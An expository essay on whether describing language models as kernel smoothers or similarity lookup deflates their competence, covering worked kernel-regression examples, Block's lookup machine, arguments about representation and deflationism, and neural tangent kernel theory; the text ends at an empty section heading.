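# Does similarity in a learned feature space still deflate a model's competence?

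## Nearest neighbours, kernel smoothing and language models

Similarity-based methods in statistics and machine learning predict the answer for a new case by comparing it with old cases whose answers are known. These methods go back to the 1950s. More recently, people have described large language models in the same way, as smoothing over or looking up similar cases in their training text.

Some of these people conclude that the model's competence, meaning the underlying capacity that would explain its good answers, must be smaller than the answers suggest, because matching new cases to old ones requires so little ability. An explanation that removes the reason to credit a system with an ability is called a deflationary account of that ability. How well this one works depends a good deal on how similarity is measured. A designer may choose the measure before any data come in, as when a program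 compares taxi rides by their length in kilometres. But training can also shape the measure, and then two inputs that look nothing alike may count as close neighbours because they call for the same answer. Whether the deflationary conclusion holds in that case depends on how the methods work.

### Predicting from stored cases

Suppose a taxi firm charges 5 euros plus 3 euros per kilometre. A program does not have this tariff. It has three receipts: 8 euros for a ride of 1 km, 14 euros for 3 km and 23 euros for 6 km. What will a ride of 4 km cost? (By the tariff, 17 euros.)

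The nearest-neighbour rule copies the answer of the closest stored case. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, stated it for classification, where a new point gets the class of the nearest labelled point. Here the closest ride is 3 km, so the prediction is 14 euros. The k-nearest-neighbour average is the mean of the k closest cases' answers. With k = 2, it uses the 3 km and 6 km rides and gives 18.50 euros.

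That average treats the two rides alike, although one is twice as far from 4 km as the other. The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes this complaint in an online notebook on language models, Shalizi (2023), *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, and then gives the remedy, which E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson proposed independently in 1964. It needs a kernel, a function K that takes two items and returns a number for how similar they are. The number should never be negative, and it should be largest when the two items are identical. The Nadaraya-Watson formula then predicts, for a new item x,

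$$\hat y(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\frac{K(x_i,x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}K(x_j,x)}$$

where the $x_i$ are the stored items and the $y_i$ their answers. Dividing by the sum of all the kernel values makes the shares add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average. Statisticians call this kernel smoothing.

A common choice of kernel is the Gaussian, $K(x,x')=e^{-(x-x')^2/2\sigma^2}$, where the width σ controls how fast similarity falls off with distance. With σ = 1 km the taxi example comes out like this:

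| Stored ride | Fare (euros) | Distance from 4 km | Kernel value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 8 | 3 | 0.011 | 0.0148 |
| 3 km | 14 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.8055 |
| 6 km | 23 | 2 | 0.135 | 0.1797 |

The prediction is 0.0148 × 8 + 0.8055 × 14 + 0.1797 × 23, or about 15.53 euros. It depends on the width σ. At σ = 0.5 the closest ride gets nearly all the weight and the prediction drops to 14.02, while at σ = 10 all three rides count almost equally and the prediction is 15.05, close to the plain mean of 15. *From kernel regression to the transformer* (Czyż, 2024) shows the same effect on 150 noisy points from a wavy curve. A width of 3 makes the predictions almost constant, a width of 0.05 makes them vary erratically, and a width near 0.25 follows the curve reasonably well.

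For a ride of 20 km, the tariff gives 65 euros, but the smoother gives 23, the fare of the longest stored ride. No choice of kernel or width can raise this prediction, because a weighted average with non-negative weights stays within the range of the values it averages. This is roughly what people mean when they say that a system "only" interpolates between cases.

### Kernel machines and feature spaces

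A kernel machine is a looser relative of the smoother. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, writes it as

$$y = g\Big(\sum_i a_i K(x,x_i)+b\Big)$$

Here x is the new input and the sum runs over the training inputs $x_i$. Training sets the coefficients $a_i$ and the constant b, and g is an optional function applied to the total. The coefficients usually depend on the known answers, but they need not be positive or add up to 1, so the output can fall outside the range of those answers. Domingos adds that the kernel may be predefined or learned.

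Suppose the kernel in the taxi example is the plain product of the two distances, $K(x,x')=x\,x'$, the 3 km ride has a coefficient of 1 and the other rides 0, b is 5, and g is left out. The machine then computes y = 3x + 5, which is the tariff, correct at 20 km and at 200 km. It still fits the description "compares the new ride with a stored one". With a Gaussian kernel of modest width, the same machine would predict roughly b for any very long ride, because every kernel value there is practically zero. The product kernel works so well only because fares rise linearly with distance. Whoever chose it either knew that or was lucky, and a good part of the machine's success comes from that choice.

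What a kernel measures becomes clearer through the idea of a feature space. In the definition that Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008) give in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning*, a feature map Φ turns each input into a vector, a list of numbers, and the kernel is the dot product of two such vectors (multiply matching entries and add up the results):

$$k(x,x')=\langle \Phi(x),\Phi(x')\rangle$$

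The space containing those vectors is the feature space. A similarity function $k$ has a feature space if and only if it is positive definite, meaning that the sum $\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j\,k(x_i,x_j)$ is nonnegative for all inputs $x_i$ and real numbers $c_i$. The vectors may have infinitely many components, but a program can still work with them because it only needs the kernel values.

If the hours of the day are treated as plain numbers, 23 is closer to 12 than to 1. If each hour t is instead placed on a circle, with Φ(t) = (cos 15t°, sin 15t°), the dot product of 23 and 1 is 0.87 and that of 23 and 12 is −0.97, so 23 is now closer to 1. *Notes on Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (2025) makes the general point that different kernels induce different geometries in feature space and correspond to different notions of similarity. Domingos gives a more striking example, using a kernel that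 comes out of a network's training. The peaks of a sine wave can be arbitrarily far apart along the input axis and still all be close together in the space where that kernel compares them.

Hofmann and colleagues also describe a simple classifier that computes the means of the positive and negative examples in the feature space and assigns a new point to the class whose mean is nearer. The boundary between the classes is a plane. When expanded, the same formula gives the new point's average kernel value with the stored positive examples, minus its average with the stored negative ones, plus a constant. The decision is therefore both an application of a general rule and a comparison with stored cases, and the mathematics doesn't favour either description.

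### From a prompt to next-token probabilities

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word (Jurafsky and Martin 2026, *Large Language Models*). In their example, the model is given the prompt "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write text, a program picks a word from this distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

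The standard design for such models is the transformer (Jurafsky and Martin, *Transformers*, 2025). *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for translation, and *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives the exact steps of the later GPT models. The sizes below are those of the 2017 model.

1. *Tokens.* Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words such as "ing" and "pre". Each has a number in a fixed vocabulary.
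2. *Embeddings.* The token's number picks out one column of a learned matrix, and that column (512 numbers long) is the token's embedding. The model adds another vector for the token's position. Without it the prompt would be a bag of words with no order.
3. *Attention layer.* From the vector at each position the layer computes a "query", and from the vectors at that position and all earlier ones it computes "keys" and "values", using learned matrices. It takes the dot product of the query with every key, divides by a constant, and turns the results into positive shares that add up to 1, by exponentiating each and dividing by the total (an operation called softmax). The output is the average of the values with those shares, which makes attention a kernel smoother over the prompt. Eight of these "heads" run side by side with different matrices. The layer combines their outputs and adds the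 result to the vector it started from.
4. *Feed-forward layer.* A small network then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector up to 2,048 numbers, replaces the negative ones with zero, multiplies back down to 512 and adds the result in. This layer compares no token with any other.
5. *Output.* Attention and feed-forward layers alternate, six of each in the stack that reads the source sentence and many more in current models. A last matrix converts the final vector into one score per vocabulary entry, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

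The numbers in all these matrices are the model's weights (different from the weights in a weighted average). Training sets the model's weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges each one in the direction that raises the probability of the token that came next in the training text.

A single attention head can only average the values it has, so it has the same limit that kept the taxi smoother from predicting more than 23 euros. The whole model does not have this limit, because the averaging produces a list of several hundred numbers, which later layers transform in ways that are not averages.

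### Prompt items and training texts

In a language model, "similar to cases it already has" can refer to two different sets of cases, and an argument can switch between them unnoticed.

The items in the prompt are present while the model runs. Attention computes a number for each pair of positions, and a researcher with access to the model can read those numbers. Users often put solved examples into a prompt. Jurafsky and Martin show a prompt that asks a multiple-choice question about programming after two similar questions with their answers. These solved questions look very much like the stored rides of the taxi program. Jurafsky and Martin stress that prompting changes only the context and the network's temporary internal values, not the weights. They also report that examples with wrong answers can still improve a model's performance, and that examples seem mainly to demonstrate the task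 and the format. This fits poorly with the view that the model is a smoother averaging the answers in the prompt, since such a smoother would pass on the wrong answers.

Another of Jurafsky and Martin's prompts asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and the most likely continuation is "Charles", then "Darwin". Neither name appears in the prompt, so the model must have got them from training. Shalizi sketches how a plain similarity method would do this. It would find contexts in the training data that resemble the present one, collect the words that followed them, smooth the counts and draw a word. One problem he lists with this sketch as an account of a real model is that the training data isn't kept for comparison. He estimates that the weights are between a billion and a hundred billion numbers, which is far too few to store it. He acknowledges that models reproduce some passages word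 for word, so a little of the text is preserved, but the rest influences the output only through its effect on the weights.

No step of the running program matches a question to similar training texts. The claim that a model does this is therefore a reconstruction and needs its own argument. Domingos offers one. For training in very small steps, he derives a formula in which a network's output is approximately that of a kernel machine over its training examples, and he reads the weights as a superposition of those examples, all stored and matched at once. He is openly deflationary, describing kernel machines as a method that "simply memorizes the data" and deep networks as kernel machines. Shalizi takes a milder view, drawing on the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who regards language models as an information-retrieval technology, something like a library catalogue. On this view, prompting resembles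 a search for passages close to the prompt, except that the model generates new text instead of fetching old text. Critics who speak of "approximate retrieval" mean something similar.

We can see from the code that an attention layer takes a weighted average over the tokens in the prompt. But this does not tell us whether, or how, resemblance to some page in the training data explains the answer "Darwin".

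### Shalizi's two headings

Shalizi concluded that attention is kernel smoothing, and he gave the part of his notebook that discusses this a double heading: "It's Just Kernel Smoothing" vs. "You Can Do That with Just Kernel Smoothing!?!" On the first reading, attention is a technique from 1964 with a grander name, and anyone who knows what smoothers do should think less of the model. The second accepts the model's results and takes them as a reason to think more of kernel smoothing. Shalizi leans towards the second, pointing out that able people worked on kernel methods in machine learning for years and got nothing like these results. He finds it humbling that a key step is so familiar, and asks what else "we" might be missing about tools we think we understand.

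His remark concerns attention, where the cases being smoothed are items in the prompt. It does not cover the feed-forward layers or resemblance to training texts, so his heading does not support the claim that "language models just smooth over their training data".

The notebook has a parallel pair of headings about Markov models, which predict the next symbol from a fixed number of preceding ones. Shalizi argues that language models are Markov models because everything beyond the maximum context length drops out. He describes a source of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. Predicting it perfectly requires only one bit of memory, to record whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. A Markov model with a fixed window cannot do this exactly, because a long enough block of 1s fills the window, though a long window gives a very good approximation. In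 this case, calling a system "just a Markov model" identifies something it cannot do, though Shalizi admits he has no idea how much this matters in practice.

Calling the taxi program "just a smoother" likewise identified a limit, since the program could not predict more than 23 euros. The corresponding limit is much harder to identify for attention in a trained transformer, because training produced the vectors being compared, the matrices that compare them and the values being averaged, and further layers then process the result. Calling attention "just" smoothing is a reason to think less of the model only if someone can name something that this kind of smoothing cannot do.

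## What an explanation must show to deflate a competence

A deflationary account combines an explanation of a performance with the claim that this explanation removes the reason to credit the system with the competence. The explanation can be true and the claim false, and the claim itself can mean several things:

- *Structure*: the system lacks the inner organisation that the competence normally involves.
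- *Reach*: the system's success will not extend beyond cases close to the stored ones.
- *Credit*: the competence belongs to someone else, for instance the authors of the training text.

The taxi programs show that these can vary separately. The Gaussian smoother has poor reach, since it fails on long rides. The product-kernel machine handles long rides. It also contains both the price per kilometre and the fixed charge, so its structure is hard to fault, though much of the credit may belong to whoever chose the kernel.

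### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that philosophers still use as the standard case. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types.

Block imagines a machine that converses by looking up its replies. English has a finite number of words, so a person could type only a finite number of strings of sentences in an hour. A large team of programmers goes through these strings and records on tape those that read as a conversation in which one side talks sense. When a user types sentence A, the machine finds the recorded strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The user types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, and so on. Block roughly estimates that there are 10<sup>15</sup>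 meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour needs about a hundred of them, which makes 10<sup>1500</sup> strings, more than there are particles in the universe. He argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence.

Block's machine gives a sensible answer to everything, but he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Limited range can't be the reason, because the machine can handle any conversation of up to an hour, and its programmers could prepare a tape for a longer one in the same way.

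Block's basic complaint is that the machine only searches a list. He also credits the programmers with its cleverness. If the machine makes a good pun, one of them thought of it. He compares the machine to a man named Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. But Block adds in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, so its lack of intelligence doesn't depend on there being programmers to credit. Their cleverness explains why its performance misleads people. Block also denies that makers always deserve the credit. A machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as children do, whatever their parents put into them.

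Block admits that he can't say much about what exactly the machine lacks. He speaks of a "richness" of processing that perhaps has to do with applying abstract principles. It need not be the human kind, he says, since Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours could be intelligent. A structural argument therefore has to show more than a difference from people. Some philosophers reject his diagnosis altogether. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

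### From exact to nearest-neighbour lookup

Suppose the machine no longer needs an exact match. It finds the stored conversation most similar to the present one and gives the reply recorded there.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes simple English-French translators. One looks up exact words in a table with entries for "cat" (*chat*) and "kitten" (*chaton*), so it can't translate "kitty". Another compares the input with known words by their pairs of adjacent letters. "Kitty" contains ki, it, tt and ty, and the first three also occur in "kitten", so this translator outputs *chaton*, a decent translation. The same rule would turn "bitten" into *chaton*, since "bitten" shares four letter pairs with "kitten".

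With nearest-neighbour lookup, the programmers no longer guarantee the range of inputs the machine can handle by listing every case. That range depends on the similarity measure, and one has to test the machine to find it.

The credit also shifts. In the original machine, somebody had thought of every exchange in full. Here the team still wrote the words, but nobody thought of giving this reply in this conversation, and its fit comes from the similarity measure. If a designer fixed the measure in advance, the designer deserves some credit for that fit. If training produced it, no person judged that the two conversations call for the same reply.

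Finding the largest number in a list is as elementary as searching a tape, so whether the machine's structure is elementary depends on how it computes the similarity. Counting shared letter pairs is elementary. A measure that puts two conversations close together exactly when the same reply suits both would have to be sensitive to nearly everything that matters in a conversation, so Block's verdict does not automatically apply to it. The verdict could still apply, because the measure could itself be a gigantic table listing a number for every pair of conversations.

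A looser similarity measure also shrinks the tape. If a thousand wordings of each sentence counted as the same sentence, Block's figure would fall from 10<sup>1500</sup> to 10<sup>1200</sup>, but the tape would still not fit in the universe. To fit, a machine would have to ignore far more than differences in wording and still answer well, or build its replies some other way.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, propose treating "it is only Block's machine" as the null hypothesis about language models. Animal psychologists have long worked this way, ruling out reflexes and simple conditioning before they credit an animal with more. The hypothesis is worth taking seriously because neural networks can memorise millions of examples with random labels, where there is no principle to discover. Millière and Buckner think that language models do reproduce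 stretches of their training text but can also blend patterns from it into new output.

### A test for inner structure

To decide whether a system has more inside it than a table, one needs some idea of what "more" would be. Yetman's answer is representation, an internal stand-in for some feature of the world or of the input. An internal state R of a system represents a feature z if it meets four conditions:

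- *Information*: R carries information about z.
- *Exploitability*: the system can exploit that information.
- *Behaviour*: exploiting it enables the system's robust z-related behaviour.
- *Role*: R plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour.

Yetman offers these conditions as jointly sufficient but leaves open whether they are necessary, so a system that fails one might still have representations.

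The first condition uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X,Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$$

The entropy H(X) is the average surprise at the value of X, and H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains once Y is known. If X is a feature that is equally likely to be yes or no, and R always matches it, then H(X) is 1 bit and H(X|R) is 0, so R carries 1 bit of information about the feature.

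Carrying information is a weak requirement on its own. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink at the printing works. Someone who navigates by the map uses it as a guide to the streets, and nothing they do depends on what it indicates about ink, so for them it represents only the streets. Someone who mops up milk with it isn't exploiting the information at all. Behaviour is "robust" if small changes in the circumstances don't upset it, including changes that never actually happen. Robust behaviour can still be unsuccessful. A person who consistently holds the map the wrong way round gets lost every time, but the map still represents the streets for them.

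In Block's machine, the current place on the tape carries complete information about the conversation so far and determines the reply, so it would be rash to say that the machine represents nothing. But no single state stands for a feature such as "the user is joking". Every joking conversation has its own stretch of tape, and the machine uses nothing that these stretches have in common. The test therefore identifies fairly well the richness that Block says the machine lacks, provided that we don't count an enormous collection of unrelated tape positions as one state. It also matters which feature a state represents. Yetman counts the groups of letter pairs in the approximate translator as representations, but they represent spelling, which is not what a translator mainly needs.

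Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model. The feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and it reaches its strongest values only when the bridge is present in the input. When Templeton and colleagues forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by claiming to be the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model actively exploits the feature. The experiment shows that the feature can drive the output, but ten times the maximum is far from normal operation. Smaller changes with correspondingly smaller effects would be better evidence for the behaviour condition.

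They also argue that one model can contain many mechanisms, from verbatim memory and word counts to compact procedures that replace many memorised facts. The question is then which mechanism handles a given task. A structural deflation may be right about a model's answer to one question and wrong about its answer to another.

### Arguments from failure

Researchers usually cannot see the mechanism, and they argue from mistakes instead. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this the robustness strategy and set it out in three steps:

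1. If a model has a capability C, it should perform robustly across every type of task for which C is enough.
2. The model fails some task of this type.
3. So C is no longer the best explanation of its successes, and one should be less confident that it has C.

Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor wonders whether the student has memorised the answers. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that missing structure can sometimes be inferred from poor generalisation in this way, but they raise four difficulties with the argument.

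The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance, which is what a system visibly does. People make mistakes when they are tired or distracted, even in things they know how to do. Language models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", and the usual explanation is that they receive the word as tokens such as "str", "aw" and "berry", not as letters. If so, the mistake is more a problem with perceiving the letters than an inability to count.

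The distinction between competence and performance is easy to abuse, because one could excuse any failure as a performance problem. Such an excuse should therefore come with a testable prediction. For example, if tokenization causes the mistakes, most of them should disappear when the model receives the letters separately.

Block addresses the same distinction when a critic objects that people, setting aside death, boredom and limited memory, could go on conversing for any length of time, while his machine could not. Block agrees, and points out that setting these limits aside requires distinguishing memory from language processing and motivation, which is already a theory of inner structure. A competence therefore can't be inferred from a record of successes alone.

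Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah. Earlier language models made the same mistake. They also gave the stock answer to the riddle about a surgeon who turns out to be the boy's mother, even when the question had been changed so that this answer no longer fitted. Psychologists don't conclude from the Moses question that people can't reason, and such mistakes don't by themselves show that a model lacks a competence either. But the parallel gives no positive reason to think that the model has the competence, and Grzankowski and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

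Good results prove little if the test questions were in the training data, a problem called contamination, so testers write new ones. But a question that differs from an old one only in the characters' names is hardly new. How different it must be is, according to Grzankowski and colleagues, a murky theoretical question that the deflationist ought to be able to answer. Claims about reach depend heavily on the answer, because "far from the training cases" means nothing until someone says how to measure the distance.

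Which failures count against a competence depends on what we take the competence to include. For example, people tend to be uncomfortable with evidence against their beliefs. If that discomfort is part of what belief is, a model without it has no beliefs, but if it only accompanies belief in humans, a model could lack it and still have beliefs.

Success on unfamiliar cases can also count against a deflationary account. Yetman cites a 2023 experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on move lists from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules. They left a quarter of the possible game tree out of the training data and tested the model on games from the whole tree. It produced legal moves 99.98% of the time. A table that only stored the training games could not have done this, but nearest-neighbour lookup with a suitable measure of similarity might have. Yetman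 regards such tests as suggestive evidence of representation, not proof.

### Arguments from origin, and the reply from levels

The second strategy in *Deflating Deflationism* is etiological, meaning that it appeals to causes, either in the training ("it learned from text full of such answers") or in the mechanism ("it only multiplies matrices"). Some of these arguments try to show that a model lacks a competence. Emily Bender and colleagues, for example, argued in 2021 that the text a language model generates has no communicative intent behind it, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model may well come to represent speakers' intentions while learning to predict what they write, and that nobody has settled which kind of history understanding requires.

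Crediting a model's output to the people who wrote its training text is also an argument from origin. This is correct when a model reproduces a newspaper article nearly word for word, but it doesn't follow for every output. Block's argument about the pun depended on a programmer having thought of that exact pun in reply to that exact conversation.

Other etiological arguments are meant to show that we don't need to appeal to reasoning or belief once training or mechanism explains the behaviour. Grzankowski and colleagues say such an argument succeeds only if the two explanations compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the deflationary one is better.

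The usual reason for doubting that the two explanations compete is that they belong to different levels. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished between what a system computes, the representations and steps it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the steps. A cash register adds, it does so digit by digit with carrying, and it uses wheels or transistors. Nobody takes the transistors as evidence that it doesn't add. Most of us also accept that a person's action can be explained both by neurons and by beliefs. Some philosophers think that neurons leave nothing for beliefs to cause, but that conclusion would apply to human beliefs as much as to a model's. Grzankowski and colleagues ask the deflationist either to accept that consequence for humans or to explain why the levels compete only in machines.

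Two explanations compete when they describe the same steps differently. Yetman places representation roughly at Marr's middle level, the level of algorithms, and the claim that a model looks up answers in a table is also about that level. So "it retrieves a stored answer" competes with "it works the answer out from represented quantities", whereas "it multiplies matrices" does not.

Whether a kernel-smoothing explanation competes with a competence explanation depends on whether the kernel is specified. "The program smooths three receipts with a Gaussian kernel of width 1 km" and "the program has the tariff" imply different fares for a 20 km ride, so checking the fare for that one ride is enough to decide between them. "The program compares new rides with old ones by some similarity measure" implies no fare at all, and it is true even of the product-kernel machine. Likewise, a description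 that appeals to a learned kernel makes no predictions until researchers measure the kernel, and its predictions may then turn out to be the same as the competence description's.

Grzankowski and colleagues make a similar complaint about deflationists' appeal to parsimony, which is a reason to prefer an explanation only when its rivals are otherwise equally good. "It predicts the next token" is compatible with every output and so doesn't predict any particular one, whereas crediting a model with an ability to track other people's beliefs predicts success on further tasks of that kind. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that when deflationists predict that a model will fail if a task changes slightly, they are relying on a more specific hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns. They also think that deflation is more plausible for reports of conscious experience, because training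 on people's descriptions of their experiences may fully explain why a model produces such descriptions.

### Holding people to the same standard

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) asks what happens when we apply the same scrutiny to humans. He uses "anthropofabulation" to mean the habit of measuring other systems against an exaggerated picture of human thought.

Buckner's most concrete case is the complaint that neural networks need too much data. The Go program AlphaGo played over 100 million games, while its opponent Lee Sedol cannot have played more than 50,000. Children seem to learn a new object from one encounter. Buckner questions this way of counting encounters. Human vision takes in about ten to twelve images per second, so ten minutes with a new toy gives a child 6,000 or 7,000 views, not counting any replay of the memory during sleep. He puts the fair total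 at tens of thousands.

He is also suspicious of words such as "genuine" and "real". One group of critics held that real learning requires the learner to demonstrate what it has learned from formal definitions, as a student does in a mathematical proof. By that standard, children never really learn to walk or talk. He thinks people can define a competence in different ways and then mistake a difference in their interests for a difference in the facts. Anyone who argues that a system is "merely" comparing cases therefore has to say which competence is missing and check that people have it in that form. They might not, since psychologists have often modelled human concepts as similarity to remembered examples.

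Equal treatment doesn't show that the machines are competent, because if a deflationary explanation holds for people and models alike, one could think less of both. When asked what he would say if people turned out to work like his machine, Block wasn't sure, but he suggested that if "intelligence" refers to whatever people do, he would have to call the machine intelligent. He regarded the possibility as a joke, since the evidence from psychology was overwhelmingly against it. Buckner doesn't claim to show that networks are intelligent either, and he deliberately leaves language out. His examples come from image recognition and games, so his particular rebuttals may not apply to language models, though the standard does.

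## Kernels fixed in advance and kernels produced by training

As with the taxi fares, saying that a system compares new cases with old ones predicts nothing until someone specifies the similarity measure. We can specify a fixed kernel before the system has seen any data, but a learned kernel only after training. The table orders four candidates by how much is settled before training.

| Similarity measure | Where it comes from | What one can predict before training |
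|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, pixel distance | A designer's choice | Every answer, given the list of stored cases |
| Tangent kernel of a very wide network | A designer's choice of architecture and starting weights | The average answer over random starting weights, given the training cases |
| Internal features of a trained network | The training data and the task | Nothing, though afterwards one can use the features to predict new cases |
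| Path kernel | The whole course of training | Nothing, though afterwards one can use it to reconstruct that one network's outputs |

### Word overlap and pixel distance

Word overlap is the number of distinct words two sentences share, divided by the number of distinct words in both together. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" score 1, the maximum. A nearest-neighbour program that has stored the first sentence, with "the man" as the answer to who got bitten, will wrongly give the same answer for the second. Anyone can predict this error without running the program.

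Pixel distance adds up the squared differences in brightness between two pictures, and its predictions are just as definite. If a picture consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it one pixel across the stripes flips every pixel, so the shifted picture is as far from the original as two pictures can be.

Measures like these suit a deflationary account because anyone can list the expected failures in advance. They also expose the account to refutation, since a system that gets both dog sentences right is not doing so by word overlap.

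### Deriving the tangent kernel

We can define a kernel for a neural network by how a training step on one example changes the network's answer to another input, even though it stores no list of cases and has no obvious kernel.

Write $f(w,x)$ for the output on input $x$ with weights $w$. Near the starting weights $w_0$, a straight-line approximation (a linearisation) describes the network well:

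$$f(w,x)\approx f(w_0,x)+\nabla f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla f(w_0,x)$ is a list with one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the output for $x$ changes as that weight changes. A step of gradient descent with step size η moves the weights by

$$w-w_0=-\eta\sum_i \ell'_i\,\nabla f(w_0,x_i)$$

where the sum runs over the training examples and $\ell'_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on example i. For the loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$, this derivative is simply the current error, output minus correct answer. Putting the second formula into the first gives the change in the output on any input x:

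$$\Delta f(x)\approx-\eta\sum_i \ell'_i\,K(x,x_i),\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla f(w_0,x)\cdot\nabla f(w_0,x')$$

K is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). Under K, two inputs are similar if correcting the output on one also moves the output on the other. For example, if $K(x,x_i)=2$, the step size is 0.1 and the output on $x_i$ is 1 too low, a training step on $x_i$ raises the output on $x$ by 0.2.

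In an ordinary network, K depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that K converges to a fixed kernel as the hidden layers of a fully connected network (one in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer) grow infinitely wide. This kernel depends only on the number of layers, the nonlinear function in each unit and the variance of the starting weights, and it stays constant during training.

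The formula is quite simple for one hidden layer whose units replace negative values with zero. Leave out the constant terms, give all inputs the same length and scale the kernel so that identical inputs score 1. For two inputs at an angle θ, the recursion in *Neural Tangent Kernel* then works out as

$$K=\frac{2(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta+\sin\theta}{2\pi}$$

The kernel is 0.47 when θ is 60°, 0.16 at 90° and 0 for opposite inputs. For pictures, θ is the angle between two lists of pixel values, so this infinitely wide network in effect compares pixels. With black as 0 and white as 1, the striped picture and its shifted copy are at 90°, so they score only 0.16 whatever the training data.

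*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) notes that researchers can use the kernel to simulate infinitely wide networks without training any parameters. Whoever chooses the architecture determines the similarity, and its predictions are available in advance, as they are for word overlap.

### Why the kernel stays fixed, and when it moves

Suppose a hidden layer has m units and the network divides the sum of their outputs by √m. If all the units' contributions change in the same direction, raising the network's output by 1 requires each to change by only about 1/√m before the division, or 0.01 with 10,000 units. The weights and gradients barely change, so the kernel barely changes too, even though the small changes in the contributions add up to the full correction.

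If the network divides by m instead, the weights of each unit have to change by about 1, however many units there are, so the kernel changes during training.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, used this kind of comparison to argue that the scale of the model matters more than its width. They call training "lazy" when the network behaves throughout like its linearisation at the starting weights. For squared error, they show that this happens when the following number is much smaller than 1:

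$$\kappa=\lVert h(w_0)-y^*\rVert\,\frac{\lVert D^2h(w_0)\rVert}{\lVert Dh(w_0)\rVert^2}$$

Here $h(w_0)$ is the function that the untrained network computes and $y^*$ is the target. $Dh$ measures how fast the function changes as the weights move, and $D^2h$ measures how fast that rate changes. So training is lazy if the function can reach the target before the rates change much. Multiplying the output by a large factor α, while keeping the initial output near zero, makes training lazy in almost any model, because the weights then need to move only about 1/α as far.

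The alternative is feature learning, also called the rich regime, in which training changes the network's internal representations. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticizes the frozen kernel because nothing that happens inside the network during training affects how its output develops. With a frozen kernel, training only adjusts how much each stored case counts.

### A network with three weights

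Both regimes show up in a network small enough to work out by hand. It takes two numbers, $x=(x_1,x_2)$, and computes

$$f(x)=a\,(w\cdot x)=a\,(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)$$

The derivative of f with respect to a is $w\cdot x$, and with respect to w it is $a\,x$. The tangent kernel is therefore

$$K(x,x')=(w\cdot x)(w\cdot x')+a^2\,(x\cdot x')$$

Suppose the correct answer is always $x_1$, so $x_2$ is irrelevant, and each input is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Training uses squared error and very small steps.

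Start with small weights, a = 0.1 and w = (0, 0.1). The kernel is $0.01\,x_1x_1'+0.02\,x_2x_2'$, which gives the irrelevant input twice the weight of the relevant one. Training ends at a = 1 and w = (1, 0), where the network computes exactly $x_1$ and the kernel has become

$$K(x,x')=2\,x_1x_1'+x_2x_2'$$

The useful feature now counts double. Nobody told the network which input mattered, except through the answers.

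If training instead starts from a = 100 and w = (0, 0), the kernel is initially $10{,}000\,(x_1x_1'+x_2x_2')$. Because a is so large, $w_1$ only has to move to about 0.01 for the network to compute $x_1$ again. But the two inputs still have equal weight in the kernel, to within about one part in a hundred million. The number κ is 0.0001 for this start and about 50 for the small one.

The two networks finish with the same outputs but different kernels, so the outputs alone don't reveal which similarity measure training has produced. The kernels give different predictions on a new problem. Suppose we fit a kernel machine with no constant term exactly to one example, (1, 1) with the answer 1, and test it on (1, −1), where the right answer is also 1. It predicts −1/3 with the kernel from the small start, 0 with the lazy network's kernel and 1/3 with the kernel after feature learning. The last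 prediction is still wrong because the irrelevant input has kept some weight, but changing the kernel alone has moved the prediction half the distance from −1/3 to 1.

### The features of a trained network as a kernel

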